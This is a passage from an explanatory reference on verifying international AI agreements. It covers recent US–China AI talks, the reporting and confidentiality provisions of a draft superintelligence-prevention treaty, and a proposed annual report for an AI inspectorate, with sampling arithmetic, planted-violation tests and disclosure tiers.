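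The governments also agreed on a direct channel for telling each other about AI incidents. This is a weak form of reporting duty, because the government that had the incident decides whether to report it and only the other government receives the report. The sentences announcing the channel don't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. A year without alerts could therefore mean that no incidents happened or that neither government reported them.

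Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the dialogue to cover testing. On 10 November, he said the two sides would exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing methods would help each country check its own companies, but would not let it check the other's.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi's reported words were more general, calling for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for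 continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major. Until they do, an inspector would have no rule to check compliance against.

An inspectorate also looks unlikely soon for political reasons. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). But he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. That would probably include an international inspectorate.

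### A draft treaty with an inspectorate

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a full treaty text of 15 articles, with commentary. The researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to prevent superintelligence until it can be built safely, and they accept that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

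Under the draft, states would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used to train some models near the state of the art in mid-2025. Runs above 10²² would need approval. Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. States would also ban research that could make these limits useless, such as work on training powerful models with far less computing.

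Scher and colleagues propose that a Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General and supervised by an Executive Council, would coordinate the checks. They modelled the council on the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 members and can outvote a minority, as it did over Iran. The council, however, would start with only two members, the United States and China, and could act only by consensus.

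The draft contains many duties to report:

| Who reports | What | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state | A register of its large chip clusters, with locations and serial numbers | Technical body | Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, then at least every 90 days |
| Each state | Planned transfers of AI chips | Technical body | At least 14 days ahead |
| Each state | Any training run above 10²² operations, with all code and data | Technical body | Before the run starts |
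| A state whose compliance another state questions | An acknowledgement, then a clarification | The state that raised the concern | Within 36 hours, then within 5 days |
| Technical body | Findings from its checks on the research bans | Executive Council | No interval given |
| Technical body | All information it receives or generates | United States and China | No interval given |
| Technical body | A summary of its tests on AI models | Officials of member states | Optional |
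| Technical body | Detailed information | Member states or the public | If the Director-General thinks it may be needed to reduce the risk of human extinction |
| A state that acts by force or sabotage against a suspected project | A statement of what it is doing and why | The public | At the start, or as soon as security permits |

The draft sets deadlines for most of what states must report but none for the technical body, and no article requires an annual report. The draft leaves many details to annexes, much as the IAEA settled the details of inspections in separate agreements with each country. But Scher and colleagues marked the places where they thought an annex was necessary, including the definition of an AI chip and the procedure for destroying old chips, and they marked none for reports by the technical body.

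### Two governments that would see everything

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the technical body would have to give the United States and China its declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, and it could not "filter or withhold" anything from them. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to insist on reaching their own conclusions, using their own intelligence services as well as the technical body's data.

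This is almost the reverse of the IAEA's confidentiality rule. The draft borrows the beginning of that rule, on precautions to protect commercial and industrial secrets, but leaves out its ban on sharing information and its exception for summarised data.

For the United States and China, the arrangement would largely make up for the missing annual report, because either government could itself count the clusters inspected, the equipment failures and the anomalies still open. IAEA members, by contrast, depend on what the Secretariat decides to report.

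The ban on withholding information fits badly with the draft's protections for whistleblowers, though. The technical body must run confidential channels for whistleblowers and disclose their identities only when strictly necessary. Suppose an engineer in Shanghai reports a hidden data centre. Read literally, the ban would require the technical body to send that report to Beijing. A Chinese official might not learn the engineer's name but could perhaps work it out from the details. An American whistleblower would run the same risk with Washington.

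Intelligence that governments share only on condition of secrecy raises a similar problem. Under the draft, an American satellite image of a suspicious site in China would go to China as soon as the technical body received it. The United States would therefore probably withhold the image, and the technical body would know less than its members. The draft requires a state to report a banned training run it discovers, but not the other intelligence it collects.

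It is also unclear who would have access to the AI models themselves. The technical body may ask for copies of a model during and after a monitored training run. One article entitles the United States and China to everything the technical body receives, but another says that states will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The second article is more specific and would probably prevail, but a company asked to hand over its most valuable asset would want more certainty.

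A list of exceptions could repair the ban on withholding, but someone in the technical body would then decide what each superpower may see. The ban exists because neither superpower would trust anyone else with that decision.

### What other members and the public would learn

Only the two council members, the United States and China, would be entitled to all the information. Other countries would accept the same limits on training and chips but receive much less. Their officials "may" learn which tests the technical body ran on a model and get a summary of the results. The council could also invite selected states to its debates and give them the sensitive information they needed to take part. A country that suspected another of cheating could ask the council for help, and the council would provide "appropriate" information.

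Every three years the council would hold a conference, open to all members, to assess how the treaty was working. The treaty would not require any document to be ready for the conference, so a delegation from outside the council would know only its own country's declarations and whatever the council had chosen to tell it. An IAEA member without a seat on the Board would at least have the year's Safeguards Implementation Report. The council alone could amend the treaty, so a delegation that found a weakness could only recommend a change.

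The public would depend on the Director-General for information. Scher and colleagues see a tension between disclosure and confidentiality, but argue that the IAEA's duty of secrecy has not stopped it from publishing "regular and detailed reports" on developments in its field. That is true of its reports on Iran but not of most of its annual safeguards report. A new inspectorate that copied the IAEA's practice could publish a lot about suspected cheats and little about itself.

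The Director-General may also have less discretion than it seems. The council appoints and can recall the Director-General, and each council member can veto the technical body's decisions. If those include decisions to publish, either the United States or China could block publication. A council member would have most reason to block a warning about an American or Chinese project, which is also the warning the public would most need.

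The only document the draft requires anyone to publish is a statement from a state that takes "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. The state must explain the purpose of the action, identify the targets and say when it would stop, but it does not have to publish its evidence. The council would review each action afterwards, but a council member that had ordered a strike could block the consensus needed to find it unjustified.

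### Whether anyone would measure the inspectors' work

The article titled "Coalition Technical Body Reviews" covers the technical body's testing of AI models, not reviews of the body itself. The draft lists seven divisions, including one for technical reviews and another for legal affairs and compliance, but none is assigned to evaluate the inspections. The OPCW, by comparison, has an internal oversight office whose yearly report goes to all OPCW members.

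The nearest thing to a performance standard is a rule that a site must switch off its AI hardware if the technical body judges that its methods can't give "sufficient assurance" that the site is complying. This is stricter than the IAEA's practice, in which a lack of access may lead only to a missing conclusion. But "sufficient" isn't quantified, and the articles don't specify who would see the reasoning. The penalty could also discourage candour, because an official who admitted that monitoring at a large data centre was weak would be shutting down a business worth billions, and so would come under heavy pressure to find the methods good enough.

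The paper's figures show why the quality of monitoring would matter. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same efficiency, 130 chips, costing roughly $4 million, could complete a banned run in the 90 days between updates of a state's register, and a data centre with 100,000 chips could do it in less than three hours.

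The IAEA's old timeliness rule tied the interval between checks to the speed of a possible violation. By that logic, quarterly declarations are only a backstop at large sites, and verification depends almost entirely on continuous monitoring. Monitoring that worked 99% of the time at a 100,000-chip site would leave gaps totaling about 88 hours a year, enough for some 30 banned runs if the operator could predict or cause them. A government that knew only that the site was "continuously monitored" would be unaware of this risk.

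Detection also gets much harder as clusters shrink. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres of about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. Their threshold is 16 H100s. A single worldwide detection rate would hide how much detection varies with cluster size.

It isn't clear whose performance a report would measure. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run in person. The two countries would interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, while the technical body coordinated the work and set the standards. If a Chinese auditor missed a violation at an American company, the fault might lie with the auditor, the Chinese government or the technical body's procedures. The council would be a poor judge of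 this because its members would be assessing their own staff.

The consensus rule would also affect the record of inspections. Any member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and if the council approved by consensus, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. The draft allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country. A year with none might mean that no member had suspicions or that a single vote had blocked every request, and the technical body would have no duty to tell the other members which.

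The draft calls for nearly every country to join, and most of them would give up the freedom to train large models in return for an assurance they could not examine. This is defensible if the agreement is really a bargain between two powers, with other countries attached, because those two would have the evidence they need. The major Cold War missile treaties had no international inspectorate, since each side checked the other and drew its own conclusions.

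### Verification papers and the first steps

Other research on AI verification focuses on how to detect violations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification mechanisms as tools or processes that give one party more confidence that another is keeping the rules. They say many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often substitute for them. If so, an AI inspectorate's finding of no violations would mean little without a record of where inspectors could and could not go.

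*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from an IAEA framework and breaks verification into subgoals. It also considers systems that would rely only on whistleblowers or only on intelligence agencies. Subgoals are useful for reporting because inspectors can meet some and miss others, as with the two parts of the IAEA's old inspection goal. An inspectorate that relied only on intelligence agencies would find it much harder to publish such results without exposing its sources.

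Scher and colleagues' paper includes yearly reporting in an appendix on how governments might work up to the treaty. In an early stage, the United States and China would track chips, issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and make "limited public disclosures" about emerging risks. Next they would set up secure communication channels, notify each other before major training runs and exchange annual confidential disclosures about their most consequential AI systems. The disclosures would cover each system's purpose and capabilities, the hardware it runs on, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not the models or algorithms themselves. Other countries could later join, using a standard format.

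The actual talks have covered parts of both stages. The incident channel resembles the secure channels, and the Shenzhen understanding on military AI would have made a fair start on the joint declaration if the governments had written it down. The governments have not announced advance notice of training runs or annual disclosures. Even with those measures, each government would be reporting on itself to a single reader. The chip register under the full treaty would also begin with self-reporting, but inspectors could go and count the chips.

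## An annual report for an AI inspectorate: contents, readers and tests

The reporting scheme below is this reference's own inference from the earlier cases, and no government or organisation has proposed it. It assumes an inspectorate built like the IAEA, with states declaring their large AI data centres and inspectors visiting some of them and running monitoring equipment at others.

### Seven items and their readers

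| Item | What it measures | For the public | For member governments only | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites declared and inspected | Coverage of the known sites | Yearly totals | Names, sizes and dates | Nobody counts the undeclared sites |
| Access requests met on time | States' cooperation | Requests made, met, late and refused; the longest delay | Each refusal, with the reason given | Staff stop asking where they expect a refusal |
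| Goal attainment | Whether inspectors met their own standard | The share attained, beside the standard | Results by type of site, and the cause of each failure | Staff make the standard easier |
| Anomalies opened, closed and their age | How well inspectors settle doubts | Counts and median age | A numbered list of open cases | Staff close easy cases and leave hard ones |
| Working order of monitoring equipment | How much of the year the equipment covered | Total hours lost | The longest gap at each site | A good average includes one long gap |
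| Staff, budget and vacancies | Capacity | Totals | Vacancies by specialism | Readers mistake effort for results |
| Planted-violation exercises | Whether inspectors recognise a violation | Number of exercises; detection rate, after a delay | Results by method of concealment | Organisers choose easy tests, or nobody fixes the faults |

Suppose inspectors ask to enter data centres 212 times in a year and get in on time 211 times, or 99.5%. If the exception is a site with 100,000 chips where they waited 12 days, the percentage is nearly worthless, because such a site could complete a run over the draft treaty's limit in less than three hours. The inspectorate should publish the longest delay beside the percentage. It should also report how many planned visits its staff never requested, because otherwise they could reach 100% by no longer asking for difficult visits.

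The OPCW has set a public precedent for reporting late declarations without naming the states. It reported in its summary for 2018 that 75 of 90 states had met the deadline for at least part of their declarations on the previous year, and that 15 had missed it.

The report should count remote visits separately from visits in person. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections of data centres and live walkthroughs that an auditor directs from a distance. Either method could check far more sites than a travelling team, but somebody at the site still holds the camera. An inspectorate that added 150 video calls to 40 visits and reported "190 inspections" would mislead its readers.

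A goal for AI inspectors might be to detect within a week, with 90% probability, that a site with more than 1,000 chips had run a job it did not declare. As with the IAEA's old figures, the share of sites where inspectors met the goal means little unless the report states the goal beside it. When staff change the goal, they should report results under both versions for a few years. Doing so would have made the change in the IAEA's reports much easier to follow.

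Counts of open anomalies mean little without their ages. An inspectorate that starts the year with 30 open cases, opens 40 and closes 40 will end with 30, whichever cases it closes. If it closed all the new ones, each remaining case is more than a year old, and these are probably the cases that matter. If it closed the 30 old cases and 10 new ones, it has no backlog from earlier years. The reason for closing a case matters too, because a case closed after the state explained the anomaly is very different from one closed because the inspectorate ran out of ways to check.

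An AI inspectorate could number its anomalies so that governments can follow individual cases without naming sites in every letter. When two countries' trade records disagree, the OPCW gives the mismatch a unique key, which lets officials discuss it without mentioning classified information.

Much of the monitoring equipment for AI exists only as proposals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) lists several, such as chips that watch memory traffic and tamper-proof enclosures for processors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds devices that intercept data passing between chips and sensors that record power use, and it warns that many of these technologies still need to be built or stress-tested. The inspectorate's equipment figures would therefore probably look bad for the first few years. Staff would have a motive to leave them out, so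 the treaty itself should require them.

Staff and budget figures are the safest to publish but the least informative about results. They show whether a plan is possible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now but labour-intensive. At the 23 inspector days that the OPCW spent on an average Schedule 2 plant in 2018, 80 visits would take 1,840 inspector days. A vacancy in a small specialist unit is more sensitive than total staff numbers. For example, disclosing that one of only two experts on tampered chips has left could help a cheat.

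### What a number of visits is worth

Probability theory gives the chance that random visits find a violation. If N is the number of declared sites, d the number in violation and m the number that inspectors visit, then

Chance of visiting at least one violating site = 1 − C(N − d, m) ÷ C(N, m)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain none of the violating sites. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses the same formula for audits of confidential data.

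If four of 200 sites are in violation and inspectors visit 40 sites chosen at random, the chance that they miss all four is 160/200 × 159/199 × 158/198 × 157/197, or about 41%. They therefore visit at least one violating site 59% of the time. With 80 visits, the figure is 87%.

Reaching a site is not the same as noticing what is wrong there. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, includes both steps in a study of how inspectors could check a large satellite constellation for hidden nuclear weapons. He multiplies the share of satellites inspected, f, by the chance κ that one inspection recognises a warhead. For small samples, the chance of discovery is then roughly 1 − (1 − κf)^d. The same idea, worked exactly, gives these results for four violating sites out of 200:

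| Sites visited | Inspectors always recognise a violation | They recognise 9 in 10 | They recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 59% | 55% | 34% |
| 80 | 87% | 83% | 59% |

An inspectorate that doubled its visits while its inspectors became half as perceptive would remain at 59%, but its annual report would show twice as many visits. This is the main reason to distrust a report that contains only counts of visits and inspectors.

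The result also depends heavily on d. If only one site is in violation, 40 visits have a 20% chance of reaching it, and inspectors would need 180 visits for a 90% chance. Karamuk and colleagues make the same point about audits. An audit that samples 10% of items will almost always catch at least one of fifty bad items, but it will miss a single bad item nine times in ten.

The inspectorate could do this arithmetic for its readers. It could write, "If four of the 200 declared sites had been in violation, we had about a 34% chance of finding at least one." That would be more useful than "We visited 40 sites and found no violations," which is true but not much use. To calculate the 34%, the inspectorate would need an estimate of κ, which it can get only by testing its inspectors.

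The figure of 200 sites is invented, and the real number could be larger. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, though not all of them run AI. Ten megawatts is roughly enough to power 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If four sites were in violation and inspectors never missed a violation at a site they visited, 40 random visits would catch at least one violator 40% of the time at the low end of that range and 12% at the high end.

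Sampling chips instead of buildings changes the number of inspections needed, because a large violation uses many chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) assumed that there were 2.5 billion usable chips and that a violation would need 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would then have a 90% chance of catching it if they examined 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips today. With that total, the same calculation gives about 4,700 checks to catch a violation that uses 10,000 chips. It gives about 355,000 checks for a violation that uses 130 chips, which could finish a run banned under the draft treaty in 90 days. The calculation also assumes that a single inspection of a chip shows what it has been doing, which nobody can guarantee yet.

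These figures cover only declared sites and known chips. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which leaves about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for about 60,000 clusters at the draft treaty's threshold of 16 chips. In one test they cite, a classifier using satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but none of the smaller ones.

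The report needs an estimate of chips produced minus chips located, alongside the number of sites declared and inspected. The estimate would be rough and, like the IAEA's "material unaccounted for", would need an explanation beside it. Without the estimate, a report could show complete coverage of declared sites even if a large programme remained hidden.

### What a cheat learns from published coverage

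Suppose the 200 sites consist of 50 large and 150 small ones, and the inspectorate sensibly makes 32 of its 40 visits to large sites because they can do more damage. A cheat with violations at four large sites faces a 99% chance that inspectors visit at least one of them. With violations at four small sites, the chance is 20%. A cheat would learn little from the total of 40 visits, but could learn from the split by size that inspectors are less likely to visit small sites. The OPCW publishes this kind of split for chemical plants.

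Publishing the split would help a dishonest company more than a dishonest government. A government that hosts 60 of the sites sees inspectors arrive and can estimate the pattern itself, but a company with two data centres can't. An AI inspectorate would have to worry about both kinds of cheater.

Publishing running totals of inspections is worse than publishing yearly totals. If everybody knows that the budget pays for 40 visits, and a monthly bulletin reports the fortieth in October, operators can break the rules in November without expecting an inspection. A similar problem arises if inspectors never return to a site in the same year, because an operator visited in February then knows that the site won't be inspected again for the rest of the year. The inspectorate should draw some repeat visits at random and publish coverage only after the year ends.

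None of this is a reason to keep the overall rate secret. Huber considers a case in which inspectors check 10% of the satellites and recognise a warhead nine times in ten. A clean result gives other countries only 43% assurance that no more than five warheads are in orbit. But a state that had put five there would still face a 37% risk of discovery, which he thinks may be enough to deter it. Deterrence works only if the state knows the risk, so an inspectorate with decent coverage gains by publishing the rate. If coverage is poor, secrecy only postpones the problem.

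### Planting violations to test the inspectors

A planted-violation exercise tests inspectors, much as the OPCW regularly tests its laboratories. It is the only item in the scheme that directly measures κ.

In the best-known example, undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security tried to carry fake weapons past Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners at American airports. ABC News reported in 2015 that the screeners had failed 67 of 70 such tests. In one, an agent set off an alarm, and the screener who then patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. The number of passengers screened that year would not have revealed these failures.

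If an inspection team recognised violations as rarely as those airport screeners did, 3 times in 70, it would have about a 7% chance of catching any of the four violating sites in the example above, even with 80 visits. Inspecting a data centre differs from screening at an airport, and inspectors with days to spend should do much better, but only a trial would show how much better.

An exercise at a data centre could run like this:

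1. An outside reviewer agrees with a host government and an operator to use a real site. A few people know, and the inspectors do not.
2. The reviewer plants something harmless that looks like a violation, such as a rack of chips missing from the register, a power sensor that repeats last week's readings, or a long training run that the logs present as several short ones.
3. The reviewer deposits a sealed description of the planted violation with the board, so that nobody can later change what counted as success.
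4. Inspectors make a normal visit and write a normal report.
5. The reviewer opens the description, compares it with the report and records whether the team found the violation, how long it took and what it missed.

The reviewer could also send a false tip through the whistleblower channel to see whether anyone follows up. The first exercises should be simple. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an audit level that includes continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception, but it cites researchers who think the highest levels of assurance are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

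A handful of exercises gives only a rough estimate. If inspectors find seven of ten planted violations, the true detection rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 35% and 93%. Even finding all ten is consistent with a true rate of about 75%. The inspectorate should pool several years of results before it publishes a rate, and should publish the range with it. The results probably also overstate how well inspectors would detect real violations, because a government hiding one could spend far more on concealment than a reviewer would.

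American airport security tests show that weaknesses can remain after a test has found them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, observed 26 covert tests for its report *Aviation Security*. It found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had become better at running tests, but that its new process for fixing the weaknesses had not fully worked. One of the report's nine recommendations was to set time limits for repairs. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a later classified report in which the Department of Homeland Security's internal watchdog found serious weaknesses in screening. Five months later, the TSA had not responded. A classified result puts little pressure on an agency, so an AI inspectorate's annual report should include the age of every unrepaired fault, as it does for anomalies.

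Test programmes can also decline. At American nuclear power plants, mock attackers stage assaults to test whether the guards can stop them. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says the only programme of this kind had been in disarray for more than three years by the time of the September 11 attacks, and argues that the regulator is now cutting its security oversight back to that level. An AI treaty should therefore set a minimum number of exercises a year, and the reviewer, not the Director General, should choose the sites and methods.

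### Totals over three parties

The IAEA can publish anonymous totals without identifying individual states because it deals with more than 180 of them, but an AI treaty might begin with three parties. If its report said "One party refused access to a declared site," an outsider with no other information would have a one-in-three chance of naming the offender, compared with one in 190 in a regime with nearly worldwide membership. An innocent party could rule itself out, leaving two candidates, or only one if the treaty had just two parties.

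Numbers in a report reveal more than its prose, because members can use a total to work out each other's figures. If a report covering three parties gives a total of nine anomalies, and party A knows that four are its own, then B and C have five between them. If C tells A that it had two, A can work out that B had three. The OPCW's total for seven chemical stockpiles has the same weakness. In a regime with 190 members, A would need almost all the others to cooperate.

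A cheating party could even use the total to find out whether the inspectors have anomalies they haven't yet raised. Suppose the inspectors have raised four anomalies with A, two with B and two with C, and the parties share these counts. If the report gives a total of nine, they can tell that the inspectors have one anomaly they haven't raised with anyone. Any party with something to hide would then start moving it. To prevent this, the public total should include only anomalies that the inspectors have already raised with the party concerned.

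Statistical offices often refuse to publish a figure that rests on too few contributors. With a minimum of five, a three-party regime could publish no totals about states' conduct. Combining several years doesn't help much, because it obscures when a refusal happened but still leaves only three parties that could have refused.

Naming the state is probably fairer, because an anonymous sentence barely protects the offender and puts the two parties that did nothing under suspicion. The treaty could adopt the advance warning that Findlay wanted for the IAEA. The state would get 60 days to correct the problem or reply, and the inspectorate would then name it and include the reply. Parties would have to accept this at the start, because a party that has already refused access will not agree to it.

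The same problem arises within each country, because only a few companies train the largest models. A table of goal attainment by type of site might have a row covering only two sites, both belonging to the same firm. Even with so few parties, the inspectorate could much more easily publish figures about its own work, such as vacancies or hours of camera failure, as long as it didn't break them down by site.

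### What to release, and when

| Information | Harm from disclosure | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model | Whoever copies them has the model | Never; they should not leave the site |
| Training methods, code and data | Rivals gain years of work, and a cheat may need fewer chips | Never |
| Serial numbers and exact locations of chips | Theft, sabotage or military targeting | Governments only; public totals by country |
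| A gap in monitoring that is still open | A cheat can use it | Governments, without technical detail; the public after the repair |
| Dates and places of planned visits | The operator can prepare | After the year ends |
| Refusals of access, by state | Embarrassment, possibly pressure from other states | After the warning period |
| Yearly totals, goal attainment, staff and budget | Little | At once |

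*Verifying International Agreements on AI* singles out models, data and code as the information that verification must protect, above all from theft. Stealing a nuclear inspector's measurements does not give the thief any uranium, but model weights are more sensitive because a stolen copy works as well as the original. The best protection is for the inspectorate never to hold the weights. Inspectors could run their checks on computers at the site and take away only the result.

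Training methods are also sensitive because limits on computing power depend on dangerous models needing a lot of it, and more efficient methods reduce that amount. An inspectorate's files on how the leading companies train their models would therefore show others how to break the treaty with fewer chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests confining inspections to the largest clusters and designing them so that they don't undermine trade secrets, which would also limit what the inspectorate could leak.

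The case for hiding locations is weaker for the biggest sites. Epoch AI has already used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities that hold about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. Listing those sites would give the public almost no new information, unlike listing small sites or serial numbers.

### Three versions compared

Three possible versions of the report would describe the delayed visit from the earlier example differently. In that example, inspectors made 212 requests for access and waited 12 days to enter a data centre with 100,000 chips.

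| | Minimal | Layered | Full publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public reads | "The inspectorate found no indication of a violation." | 211 of 212 requests met on time; longest delay 12 days; the state's name after 60 days | The state, the site, the dates and the operator's explanation |
| What governments read | The delay, with the state and the site | The same, plus what the delay did to goal attainment | The same text as the public |
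| What stays with the staff and the site | Everything else | Weights, methods, open gaps in detail | Weights, methods, open gaps in detail |

The best argument for the minimal version is that two rival powers might accept inspections only if no newspaper can use the results against them, and an agreement with a brief public report is better than no agreement. If both powers see all the raw data, as the draft treaty provides, the agreement can still work between them. The minimal version also suits the first year or two, when half the sensors may not work and the inspectors are still learning. Its disadvantage is that smaller states and the public would get only one sentence.

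The case for full publication is strongest where suspicion is already high, as with the IAEA's reports on Iran. A published text can't leak, and a small country's ministry gets the same report as Washington. The inspectorate's staff also can't keep quiet about their own failures. But they may write a blander report because everyone will read it, as Findlay suspected after an earlier IAEA report leaked. A treaty that lists the required figures reduces that risk but can't remove it, because the list doesn't cover how candid the text is.

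The layered version has a precedent in American law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must report every year to two committees of Congress, in classified and unclassified forms, on the results of each mock-attack exercise and on what the plant did about them. The public version for 2023 appeared in July 2024 and covered 184 security inspections, 18 of which included mock attacks, according to Nuclear News' *NRC publishes report to Congress on security findings* (2024).

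The main advantage of the layered version is that it judges each item separately, so a legitimate secret about one camera doesn't make the staffing figures secret too. Its weakness is that the people who sort the material have an interest in the result. Of the three, it looks like the best choice for an AI inspectorate, provided that the treaty assigns each item to a layer and the staff can't move an item to a more secret layer without a board vote. With only three parties, it also needs the naming rule, or its public layer will be almost empty.

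### Who vouches for the secret figures

In a layered report, the public has to trust some figures without seeing the records behind them. The inspectorate's own audit office is the obvious choice to certify those figures, but its head works for the Director General. The board is a weak alternative when its members supply the inspectors, as the United States and China would under the draft treaty.

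A panel of outside auditors would be better. Each of the largest powers could appoint one member, and the states without a seat on the board could jointly appoint another. Members would need clearance to read the inspection files, and would sign a public statement that included any dissents. A statement signed by both an American and a Chinese auditor would persuade more people than any assurance from the staff. If one refused to sign for political reasons, readers would at least see the refusal and the stated reason.

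The panel could not check every file, so it would need a sample, which the staff should not choose. Karamuk and colleagues have built a method for drawing one. The staff compute a digital fingerprint of every file and register the list with several independent servers, without showing anyone the contents. A public network that produces a new random number every few seconds then determines which files the auditors open. Nobody can swap a file after the draw without changing its fingerprint, and anyone can check later that the auditors opened the files the random number picked. Locking a list of 100,000 items takes about a fifth of a second.

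If ten files out of 1,000 contained false figures and the auditors opened 100, they would miss all ten in 35% of draws. The staff could cheat by secretly registering the same files several times and showing only the most favorable draw. With five tries, the chance that at least one draw misses all ten bad files rises to 88%. To prevent this, the auditors fix the name of the audit beforehand, and each server accepts only one list of files under that name.

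The method proves that the sample was drawn at random from the registered list but, as the researchers acknowledge, not that the list was complete. If inspectors never wrote up an anomaly, there is no file to sample. The auditors would have to look for missing files, for example by comparing travel records with inspection reports or by asking governments which letters they had received. They should also attend some of the planted-violation exercises, as the GAO's auditors did at airports.

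The statement can be short and still be useful. The public summary of DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) omits the test results, which are classified or otherwise restricted. But it does disclose that the department's inspector general, who is outside the TSA, ran covert tests, found weaknesses in the screeners' performance, the procedures and the equipment, and made three recommendations.

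An AI panel could go a little further and list the published figures it had checked against the files, those it could not confirm, and the number of earlier recommendations still open after a year. It should publish this statement on a fixed date, without needing permission from the board or the Director General, because the statement will matter most when one of them would rather delay it.
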